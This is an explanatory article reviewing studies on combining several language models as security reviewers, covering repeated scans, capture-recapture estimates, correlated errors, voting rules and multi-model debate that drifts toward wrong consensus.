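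But Snyk's scanner does not catch every real flaw, and two findings it did not report appeared in every run. In one project, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could inject commands into a database query, but the function only printed the query and returned an empty list. In another, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that was probably real. Recurrence could not separate the false finding from the probably real one, so a reviewer had to read the code.

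### Better instructions and more context

Galea Curmi and Wilde also tested how much four of the models depended on the prompt. The first version was a short request to look for vulnerabilities. The second, which the main comparison also used, described types of vulnerability, explained how to rate them and listed common false positives. The third added a map of the program, made with the code-analysis tool CodeQL, that showed which functions call which, where outside input enters, and where the program does something risky with it.

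| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |

The numbers are confirmed security flaws per run, averaged over two runs. In the study's main result, which compares the short prompt with the detailed prompt plus the map, the weakest model improved by 96%, GLM-5.1 by 38% and Composer-2.5 by 20%, while GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, did not improve. One plausible explanation is that weaker models stop early and do not trace how input travels through the program, so they benefit when someone has traced it for them. A stronger model can work this out from the code, and the extra text may only distract it.

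The middle column shows that the detailed prompt helped all four models, but adding the map helped only Gemma and made the other three worse. GLM-5.1 fell from 71.5 flaws to 42. The figures for the detailed prompt come from the main comparison, where GLM-5.1's runs cost about three times as much as its runs with the map, so part of the drop may be because it did less work with the map. With only two runs per version, the smaller differences could also be due to chance. In a separate test on 21 C and C++ files, each with a known vulnerability, all four models found one or two more vulnerabilities with the map than without it.

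Another version of the prompt was closer to a configuration review because it added the project's documentation and deployment settings, including Docker and Kubernetes files, to the detailed instructions. All four models found fewer flaws with this version than with the detailed instructions alone. They were searching for flaws in code, so the result doesn't show how well they would find weaknesses in the settings. But like KubeGuard's results with system logs, it suggests that attaching more files is not enough.

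Improving the prompt may be the best first step for a team with only one model and a vague prompt. GLM-5.1 found about 41 additional flaws per run with a better prompt, more than any setup in the main comparison gained from a second run.

### Estimating what every reviewer missed

A pooled list shows what at least one reviewer found. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between the reviewers' lists to estimate how much all of them missed. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then make a second catch and see how many are already marked. If half are marked, the first catch probably contained about half the population.

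Suppose model A finds 20 real weaknesses in a configuration, model B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. A found 10 of B's 15 weaknesses, or two-thirds. If A also found two-thirds of all the weaknesses, there are 30 in total. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two list lengths divided by the number of shared items, here 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the models found 25 different weaknesses, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

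The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. Neither is likely to be true of language models. A configuration might have 20 obvious weaknesses, each of which a model has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each of two models finds 18 obvious weaknesses and 2 obscure ones. About 16.4 weaknesses are on both lists, almost all of them obvious. The formula estimates a total of 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24. Together, the models find 23.6 on average, so the review appears nearly complete even though more than 16 weaknesses remain.

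The size of the error depends on how closely the models' strengths match. Let *p* be model A's chance of finding a given weakness and *q* be model B's. With *N* weaknesses in total, the estimate is roughly

*N* × (mean of *p* × mean of *q*) / (mean of *p* × mean of *q* + covariance of *p* and *q*).

If both models tend to find the same weaknesses easily and struggle with the same others, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. If they specialise in different weaknesses, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. The estimate excludes weaknesses that neither model can ever find, because they add nothing to either list.

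Two runs of one model miss nearly all the same flaws, so estimating the total from their overlap gives too low a number, as it did for Conduit. GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in one run and 115 in the other, with 82 in common, which gives an estimated total of 178. The other setups brought the known total to 265. Gemma found 19 flaws in one run and 23 in the other, including all of the first 19. The same method gives an estimated total of 23, which would mean Gemma had found every flaw.

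Different models can produce almost the same error. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 code changes from projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL, each containing a known vulnerability. The total matches Conduit's by coincidence. GPT-6 sol found 202 of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. The formula gives a total of about 208, only 2 more than the 206 the models found between them, but they had missed 59. Both models come from the same developer, which probably makes them more alike than most pairs.

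Using a wider variety of models helped in this test. The best single model found 207 of the vulnerabilities, the three leading models together found 238, and all eight together found 242. But no model found the remaining 23. If the models had missed vulnerabilities independently at their observed rates, the expected number missed by all eight would have been less than one. Yang and colleagues could not determine whether the cause was difficult vulnerabilities, overly strict marking, errors by the model that judged the answers, or similar training.

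Claude Opus 5.5 missed all 23 in an ordinary coding tool but found six of them in a more thorough security tool from Anthropic. The reports containing those six listed between 14 and 32 findings each, so a reviewer would have had much more to check.

Software engineers met the same bias when they began using capture-recapture in the early 1990s for inspections, in which several people read a document separately and then compare the defects they found. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on inspections by NASA professionals, using documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. The paper recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others.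 Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the method underestimated the remaining faults, and improved it with a correction based on past experience.

More runs can refine an estimate, but they do not remove the blind spots. From the ten Pillow scans, Wu and colleagues estimated that their system, which had reported 243 locations so far, could eventually report about 302. They point out that this estimate covers whatever the same rules and model would flag if the scans continued, including false positives, and not the number of vulnerabilities in Pillow.

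A team reviewing a configuration should therefore remove the false positives from both lists and treat the resulting estimate as a rough minimum. If many weaknesses appear to remain, another search is probably worthwhile. If none appear to remain, the models may just have missed the same weaknesses.

The team can also measure recall directly by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the configuration and counting how many the models find, a method proposed for software testing in 1972. If the models find six of ten planted weaknesses, they may have found a similar share of the real ones. Briand and colleagues note that critics of the original method argued that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The example service's deployment role would therefore be a better weakness to plant than its privileged container.

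## When a second model repeats the first one's mistakes

Planting known errors also lets a researcher measure how much a second model adds, because the researcher knows what both reviewers missed. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 30 Korean-language documents written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude then planted five errors in each, 150 in total, ranging from wrong facts and contradictions to steps that would fail in a real environment.

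Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the documents under ten conditions, with 90 sessions for each. Newer models have since surpassed all four. The conditions differed in which model did the review, whether it saw the original request, and whether Claude reviewed its own work in the same conversation or a new one. A program compared the findings with the planted errors by line number and keywords. The table shows the main result, from reviewers that saw only the document.

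| Reviews | Planted errors matched |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) |
| One each by Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 (58.0%) |

With the same number of reviews, the mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than the two Claude reviews (95% confidence interval 7 to 22). But GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as the two Claude reviews together, so it may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 documents with complete data, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Song acknowledges that the experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a more capable one.

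Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but less capable model than Claude, had an F1 score of 24% to 27%, against 28.6% for Claude's own reviews in a fresh session. A weak reviewer could still find a few errors that Claude missed, but Song does not report results for the two models' reviews combined.

Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors between them, and both found 35 of those 85 (41.2%). If they had worked independently at their observed rates, they would have shared only about 24 errors, and both would have missed 54 instead of 65. Capture-recapture would have hidden much of this problem by estimating the total at only about 102 errors (56 × 64 / 35).

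The exact size of the gain is uncertain. Claude's three runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the published comparison uses the best run. Two-thirds of Claude's reviews in that run were in English, but the matching program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed errors that Claude found. Nobody checked the matches by hand. When Song recalculated the comparison on an older public dataset, the mixed pair gained only half a percentage point, which could be due to chance.

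The results by type of error matter more for configurations, because their reviewers constantly face errors that depend on the operating environment. These errors were among the hardest to find. Claude in a fresh session found 13% of them, and GPT-5.4 did best with 26% to 31%.

A different model also adds its own false reports. Using a keyword search, Song traced 187 of the 1,995 false positives from GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer wrongly reported that a tool or feature did not exist. A model trained before a cloud provider introduced a setting could make the same mistake about a valid configuration.

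### What a repeated round adds

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on the same documents, which tested whether one model benefits from a second round. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each document, asked questions about it, received answers from a separate session and reviewed it again. False positives rose by 62%, from 5.23 to 8.47 per document, and precision fell from 30% to 20%. Recall rose from 53% to 61%, although Song's later paper summarises the result as an increase in false positives "without improving recall".

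According to Song, a reviewer who has to find something new starts inventing problems. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings criticised the answers to the questions instead of the document. But pressure to find something new may not be the main cause. The first round produced 5.23 false positives per document, and the second added only 3.24. The number of real errors found fell more sharply, from 2.67 to 0.37, because the first round had already found the easy ones. A second review with no information from the first had similar results, adding 0.43 real errors and 4.47 false positives.

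If this is right, extra reviews of the same material will tend to have lower precision than the first, whichever model does them. The figures probably overstate the problem, because the program also counted real errors as false positives if nobody had planted them.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

The strongest evidence that models share mistakes comes from multiple-choice questions, where researchers can compare the wrong answers directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models on the Helm leaderboard. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so they would have matched a third of the time if they had chosen among them at random.

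Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Choosing strong models from different companies may therefore not give a team independent reviewers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A team that used both would gain little from the second.

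A baseline of one third is too low if one wrong option is much more tempting than the others. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still shared modestly more errors than chance would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike.

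Tieman and Markou measured how similar models were by compressing their answers to unrelated prompts, since texts with similar patterns compress better together. A team could choose its reviewer models this way, which may be more informative than choosing them by company. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that errors were not noticeably more similar within a model family than between families.

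Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about future events. The paper compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. The measure exaggerates shared bias because it subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. The result still shows that asking all three models gave little protection against being wrong.

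When models share errors, their majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini, scored 90.5%. Among the models that got a question wrong, 87% on average chose the same wrong option.

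Majority voting would help a team that didn't know which model was best. In Manrique and colleagues' results, the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored about ten points above the 15-model average of 75%, so their conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. Still, if 15 models with that average had made independent errors, the majority would have been correct about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone did not show which one.

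Some of the hardest questions depended on a document that wasn't in the prompt, or on a court ruling issued after the models were trained. A vote among models can't supply missing information. A configuration review would have the same problem if nobody gave the models the load balancer's settings.

A majority vote can also do worse than the best model in the group when the models differ in ability. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared the majority vote of each of the 455 possible trios from 15 models with the trio's best member. The vote was worse by ten percentage points on average on a hard benchmark and by two on an easier mix, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. When Chen combined different models of similar ability, they beat repeated answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average.

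Choosing only strong models doesn't guarantee a gain either. In *SLMJury* (2026), which used small models as judges, the best vote by three of the top five judges was just 0.06 points more accurate than the best judge alone.

### The arithmetic of pooling, majority and unanimity

Suppose three reviewers work independently and each catch 60% of the real weaknesses in a configuration. If the team keeps every finding, it catches 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%, of the weaknesses. If it keeps only the findings that at least two reviewers report, it catches 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or 64.8%. If it keeps only those that all three report, it catches 0.6³, or 21.6%.

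In the earlier admin port example, each reviewer has a 30% chance of raising the same false positive. Pooling all findings keeps it 65.7% of the time, compared with 21.6% for a majority vote and 2.7% for a unanimous one.

Suppose that all three reviewers miss the same 20% of weaknesses, and that each independently misses 25% of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 40%, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the overlap. But the chance that all three miss a weakness is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³, or 21.25%, instead of the 6.4% expected if all their misses were independent. False positives can work the same way. If 20% of the harmless settings fool every reviewer, and each reviewer has a 12.5% chance of reporting any of the others, each reports 30% of harmless settings overall.

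| Rule | Weaknesses caught, independent | Weaknesses caught, shared errors | False positives kept, independent | False positives kept, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Pooling | 93.6% | 78.8% | 65.7% | 46.4% |
| Majority | 64.8% | 67.5% | 21.6% | 23.4% |
| Unanimity | 21.6% | 33.8% | 2.7% | 20.2% |

Shared errors hardly affect the majority vote, which wasn't much better than one reviewer at catching weaknesses. They do much more damage to pooling and unanimity. Pooling loses a large part of its extra recall, and adding reviewers can't restore it, because even an unlimited number would catch only 80% of weaknesses. With shared errors, unanimity catches more weaknesses but lets through more than seven times as many false positives.

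In a hypothetical configuration with ten real weaknesses and 20 harmless settings that look dangerous, one reviewer would report six of each on average, so half of its findings would be real. If the three reviewers were independent, 80% of their unanimous findings would be real. With the shared errors, only 46% would be, making a unanimous finding slightly less trustworthy than one from a single reviewer. The result depends on the numbers chosen, and a team that knows only how each model performs alone can't tell how far to trust its own unanimous findings.

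The example assumes a realistic amount of overlap between two reviewers' misses. The correlation between their misses is 0.375, where 0 would mean they miss weaknesses independently. Song's figures for Claude and GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.31, and Chen measured an average of 0.27 on programming problems and 0.53 on mathematics.

The calculation above is an instance of a formula that Chen uses. If a share *π* of the problems defeats every model, and each of *m* models independently fails on a share *a* of the others, the chance that all of them fail is

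*π* + (1 − *π*) × *a*^*m*.

As *m* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but *π* remains. Chen also proves that, with three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together. In a test of 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, all the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on 2.1% of problems. In a test of 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, all the models failed on the same five. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were among the strongest available in mid-2026. These counts are small, so the percentages are rough.

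Multiple-choice tests may also understate how often all the models fail, because with enough models one is likely to guess correctly. Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions. Each had been answered correctly by at least one model when the options were included, but without them no model correctly answered ten of the questions. A configuration review is also open-ended, since the reviewer has no list of possible weaknesses to choose from.

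The share of weaknesses that every reviewer misses can also depend on which files the reviewers receive. In the example service, two of the four real weaknesses are in the AWS settings, so pooling reviews that cover only the Kubernetes manifests can't raise recall above 50%.

### Votes on real vulnerabilities

*Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2025) tested voting on code from the Linux kernel. Ten open-weight models, all now very dated, judged two versions of each piece of code, from before and after the developers fixed a vulnerability. A version counted as vulnerable only if at least 70% of the models called it vulnerable.

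Voting reduced false positives but missed more flaws, as the arithmetic predicts for a strict threshold. The group was right more often than seven of the ten models on the fixed code, but less often than seven of the ten on the vulnerable code. In one case, only two models recognised a flaw that let a malformed directory overload the processor, so the vote discarded their finding.

The vote seems mainly to have changed how readily the group flagged code as vulnerable. Llama 3 8B correctly flagged 286 vulnerable pieces of code but correctly cleared only 17 fixed ones, so it was labelling almost everything vulnerable. The larger Llama 3 70B correctly flagged 88 and cleared 210. In total, the small model made 303 correct judgements, the large one 298 and the vote 315. The best single model, Gemma 2 27B, made 320. None of the models was good at telling vulnerable code from fixed code, and voting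 could not make up for that.

The study's main claim is more favourable to the group, whose accuracy was about 60%, ten to twelve points above the average model, with a 60% voting threshold and prompts that named the vulnerability. This is hard to reconcile with the published counts for the same prompts at a 70% threshold, where the group made 292 correct judgements and the individual models made between 292 and 305. For both results to be right, requiring seven votes instead of six would have to remove the group's entire advantage.

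*Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (Sabir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the three rules using four old models, including GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 7B, to detect vulnerabilities in short C and Python programs. Pooling had a recall of 42% and a precision of 16%. A majority vote had a precision of about 51%, and its F1 score of 0.36 implies a recall of roughly 28%. Unanimity missed most of the vulnerabilities.

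The order is what the arithmetic predicts, but the pooled recall is far below the 93.6% of the independent example because the models were individually weak and tended to miss the same flaws. The pooled list included every case of two familiar flaws, which let an attacker insert database commands or web scripts. Integer overflows and writes outside a program's allotted memory were hard to find under every rule. In a configuration review, every model could similarly notice the privileged container but miss the deployment role.

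Sabir and colleagues also tested ten ways of generating secure code. When the models checked one another without other tools, 57% to 71% of the programs in one test set were secure, compared with about 48% for single models. Most of the methods that added CodeQL, the code-analysis tool, did considerably better, and the best reached 97%. But the study also used CodeQL to judge whether the final code was secure, so these methods could remove the same problems that the final check looked for. The comparison is good evidence that models working together missed problems that CodeQL caught, but weaker evidence that the resulting code was safe.

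Models trained for the task still need to be combined carefully. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, trained five older models on labelled code. The models had similar overall scores but were right about different samples, so combining them should have helped. But on datasets where safe code greatly outnumbered vulnerable code, the only standard method that helped was boosting, which trains each new model to concentrate on the errors of the earlier ones. Most settings in a real configuration are also harmless, and a team that only collects verdicts from general-purpose models isn't doing anything like boosting.

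*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) reports the largest test of voting rules. It uses 174,384 yes-or-no verdicts from 28 models on four tasks, including deciding whether short Python programs were correct. It estimates how strongly errors were related by assuming that each verdict came from a hidden score and calculating the correlation between the scores. The correlation averaged about 0.6 for models from different families. For repeated answers from one model, the median was 1.0, so voting among three of them had almost no benefit.

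In the Conduit scans, a second run of the same model found many new flaws, but the task was different from Li and Hai's. They asked for a verdict on one short item at a time, while a model searching a large program can look in different places on each run. Repeating a search is therefore more promising than asking the same model again whether a particular finding is real.

Li and Hai also derive how much error remains when the number of voters is unlimited. If each model is right with probability *p* and the hidden scores have correlation *ρ*, the majority is still wrong with probability

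Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and *ρ* = 0.6, this is about 14%. One model alone would be wrong 20% of the time, so even an infinite panel would remove less than a third of the errors.

### Which rule to use

Pooling is best when missing a weakness would do serious harm and findings are easy to check. For the configuration with ten weaknesses and 20 harmless settings, assuming the shared errors, pooling finds about 1.1 more weaknesses than a majority vote but also produces about 4.6 more false positives. It is therefore worthwhile if missing a weakness is more than about four times as bad as having to check a false positive. Missing a publicly readable bucket of customer data almost certainly is. The reviewers don't all have to be equally good, but a very weak one may add little except false positives.

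A majority vote suits a team that can't check everything on the pooled list and has several models of similar ability. It removes many one-off false positives but also discards weaknesses that only one model notices, so it is a poor way to find something like the deployment role. If one model is clearly better than the others, its own list may be more accurate than the vote.

Requiring every model to report a finding before keeping it is too strict, but agreement can help decide which findings to check first. Even unanimous findings still need checking, because the models may all misjudge the same setting. A configuration may also be unsafe even if no model objects to it. In the example, all three reviewers miss a given weakness 21.25% of the time, more than three times as often as independent reviewers would.

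Choosing a rule based on how serious each kind of mistake is may matter more than modelling the correlations precisely. Li and Hai measured an average loss, combining both kinds of mistake, of 60.25 for majority voting. Adjusting the threshold to reflect how serious each kind was, while still assuming independence, reduced the loss to 52.50. Accounting for the correlations as well reduced it only to 50.77. Their models voted on items with known answers, so a team would need a set of settings it had already checked before it could tune a threshold this way.

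## How discussion moves models toward a wrong consensus

Discussion, unlike voting, can change a reviewer's verdict. A model with a correct finding may convince the others or be persuaded to drop it. Researchers have measured which happens more often, mostly with multiple-choice and mathematics questions, where they can check against known answers whether a debate improved the verdict. None of the experiments below used a security configuration.

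### How often a correct answer prevails

The disagreement collapse rate of Yao and colleagues covers debates that start divided with at least one model right, and it counts both a wrong consensus and continued disagreement as failures. The difference matters in a security review because a person can investigate if one model still flags the deployment role as dangerous after five rounds, whereas a wrong consensus gives nobody a reason to look.

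The table shows results after five rounds on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, both now dated.

| Debaters | Collapse rate, no judge | Accuracy, no judge | Collapse rate, judge | Accuracy, judge | Best model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama | 86.36% | 83.70% | 41.18% | 85.25% | 85.01% |
| Two Qwen | 81.71% | 83.62% | 41.27% | 86.65% | 85.50% |
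| Qwen and Llama | 80.41% | 81.00% | 35.51% | 86.49% | 85.50% |
| Three Llama | 49.35% | 84.52% | 38.89% | 85.42% | 85.01% |
| Three Qwen | 43.36% | 85.59% | 50.00% | 86.08% | 85.50% |

Two copies of Llama had the highest collapse rate and were less accurate after debating than one copy alone. Accuracy fell by only about a point because the models agreed on most questions from the start.

Collapse rates may be lower with three debaters because three models can start with two right and one wrong, and then following the majority leads to the correct answer. Two models that disagree have no majority to follow. Yao and colleagues suggest instead that larger groups resist pressure better. The rates with a judge are also less impressive than they look. A judge has to pick an answer, so the debate can't end in disagreement, and a judge that chose at random between two debaters would have a collapse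 rate of 50%.

Debate looked better on MMLU Pro, a harder test, where three Qwen debaters without a judge scored 72.10% and one Qwen alone scored 66.46%. But the gain may come from having three answers rather than from discussing them.

To find out why models gave up correct answers, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score how much each debater echoed the others without reasoning of its own. Across the CommonsenseQA setups, debaters with higher scores abandoned correct answers more often (correlation 0.90). The scores rose in later rounds, so the researchers recommend stopping the debate after two or three rounds.

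They also wrote eight system prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" who puts accuracy above agreement to a "peacemaker" who tries to please the other debaters. Pairs of peacemakers tended to do worst, and the best groups usually mixed agreeable and contrary debaters. One exception was the Qwen and Llama pair on CommonsenseQA, which did best with two troublemakers but still scored only 82.06%, less than Qwen alone. For two Qwens, the best of 45 combinations beat using no special prompts by only a quarter of a point, and even that gain is exaggerated because the combination was chosen using the same questions it was scored on.

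### Ten copies of a small model

Models can also improve an answer by reconsidering it alone, so a fair test of debate needs to compare it with self-correction. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna gave ten copies of a small model the same problem for three rounds under three conditions. In the debate, each copy received the other nine copies' answers, confidence scores and shortened reasoning. In self-correction, each copy received only its own previous answer. In the third condition, each copy received reasoning about unrelated problems, which helps separate the effect of relevant arguments from the effect of a longer prompt. The group's verdict was its most common answer.

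| Model and test | Debate | Self-correction | Irrelevant reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, multiple choice | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

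Debate did worse than self-correction in all six cases, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. In five of the six, it did worse than irrelevant reasoning. By the paper's count, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) as self-correction, mainly because every copy read the reasoning of nine others.

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways debate fails, the first of which is conformity. On the multiple-choice questions, 85.5% of the Qwen copies gave the answer that had been most common in the previous round, but this figure seems to include copies that had held that answer all along. An average of 87.2% of the copies already agreed before any discussion, so the 85.5% could have arisen even if no copy had influenced another. The mathematics problems provide better evidence, because agreement among the Qwen copies rose from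 58.4% to 83.5% with debate but only to 73.0% with self-correction.

Seeing peers' reasoning can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. On the mathematics problems, Ministral copies with the correct answer gave it up 70.0% of the time after seeing the others' work. In 100 cases, self-correction with Ministral solved a mathematics problem that debate got wrong, and in 56 of these, most of the copies had been right before the debate. The 70.0% rate was extreme, since Ministral's rate on multiple choice was 14.8% and Qwen's on mathematics was 6.9%, barely above the 6.2% for self-correction.

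The remaining failure occurs when at least one copy has the correct answer but the vote picks another. For Ministral on mathematics, at least one copy was right 53.0% of the time and the group 20.7%, a gap of 32.3 points. This gap is a poor measure of the harm done by debate, because debate can shrink it by eliminating the last correct answer. On multiple choice, all three models had a larger gap with self-correction than with debate. Llama's was 41.7 points with self-correction and 24.3 with debate, because 89.3% of the groups that worked separately still contained a correct answer at the end, but only 69.3% of those that debated did. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses among four options. Still, the loss of correct answers matters most to a team that pools findings, since a finding that only one reviewer made can disappear before anyone checks it.

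Newer or larger models may behave differently, but the evidence is limited. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model also did worse on mathematics with debate (58.6%) than without it (63.0%). Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, did better on multiple-choice questions with debate (90%) than without it (87%), but this was one run of 100 questions.

### Why debate may add nothing to a vote

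*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote taken before the debate begins. On seven benchmarks, one copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, a vote among five copies averaged 76.9%, and the best form of debate among five copies averaged 73.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Using several answers raised the average score, but discussing them removed part of the gain.

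To explain this, Choi and colleagues modelled a debater as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The debater gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, it adds one unit of weight to an answer for every model that gave it. Suppose the weights add up to *A*, the correct answer's share is *p*, and the debater sees *n* answers, each correct with average probability *q*. Its expected share for the correct answer after the round is

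(*A* × *p* + *n* × *q*) / (*A* + *n*).

If *q* equals *p*, this is simply *p*, so the debater is no more likely to be right than before.

Suppose three identical reviewers each have a 30% chance of recognising the deployment role as dangerous, modelled as 3 units of weight out of 10. Each reviewer reads all three verdicts, including its own, and each verdict adds one unit of weight for or against reporting the role. If none of them reports it, each reviewer's chance of recognising the danger falls to 3/13, or 23%. If one, two or three report it, the chance rises to 31%, 38% or 46%. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is still exactly 30%. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

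In the simplest form of consensus drift, the three reviewers become more likely to agree because they all add the same verdicts to their weights, but their average accuracy does not improve.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Every answer counts equally, however good the reasoning behind it. A debater changes its answer only by counting the others' answers, never because an argument leads it to check the configuration again. The models whose answers it reads must also, on average, be as likely to be right as it is, which holds for identical copies that all read one another. If the models differ, the formula makes a strong reviewer less likely to be right and weaker ones more likely. Choi and colleagues prove a related result for mixed groups, in which a group-wide measure of belief in the correct answer stays constant on average.

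They support voting with a proof that, given enough voters, the majority is almost certain to be right if the correct answer is the most likely one. But the proof assumes that the voters answer independently, which models with shared errors don't. And if most reviewers tend to miss the deployment role, adding voters makes a wrong verdict more likely.

Choi and colleagues then stopped any copy that had found the correct answer from changing it, and average accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 83%. A real team can't do this because it doesn't know the correct answer. Two practical versions, which used the previous round's majority as a guide, reached 75% and 76%, slightly below the 77% from voting without debate.

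### When arguments help

The strongest reply comes from experiments in which models respond to an argument's content as well as to the number of models that support it. *When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the difference between debate and voting into three parts. Debate does better when it recovers a correct answer that the vote rejected or finds one that no model had at the start, and it does worse when it overturns a correct vote.

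Suppose three reviewers judge 100 settings and their vote is right on 70. On 12 of the other 30, at least one reviewer was right. If a debate corrects 6 of these 12 and 1 of the remaining 18, it gains 7 correct verdicts. If it also overturns 10% of the 70 verdicts that were already correct, it loses 7, and there is no net gain. When reviewers are mostly accurate, a debate therefore improves the result only if it rarely overturns correct verdicts.

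Zhao and colleagues tested groups of four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 multiple-choice questions. In one group, at least one copy started with the correct answer to 84.0% of the questions, but a vote chose it for only 72.3%. Five rounds of debate raised the group's score to 76.3%, closing about a third of that gap. By then, at least one copy still had the correct answer for only 76.3% of the questions, so more rounds could hardly have raised the score further.

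In another test, the researchers kept the candidate answers fixed and changed only the explanations that a model read. The explanations were similar in length and didn't include the answers. Correct reasoning still moved the models further toward the right answer than wrong reasoning did, which contradicts the assumption that debaters only count votes. But Zhao and colleagues do not claim that debate is generally better. Ordinary debate beat a vote by 3.2 points on average for Qwen3-4B, and 2.5 of those points came from one set of 60 questions about morality.

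Another approach gives more weight to confident debaters. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves within Choi's framework that this raises the expected belief in the correct answer, as long as confident answers are right more often. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence accurately and to use the confidence of others, and they started debates with more varied answers. The combination scored 93.2% on school mathematics, compared with 90.8% for a vote and 84.7% for ordinary debate. On the broad knowledge test MMLU, it beat voting by only half a point.

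The training matters because untrained models' confidence scores carry very little information. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, 78.5% to 95.6% of the scores were the maximum of 100 before discussion began, depending on the model. A reviewer's stated certainty about its own finding is therefore little reason for the others to believe it.

*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training models to criticise what they read can make debate improve accuracy on average. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi's result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a majority vote under different assumptions. The two proofs are compatible, and which one applies depends on whether the debaters can tell a good argument from a bad one.

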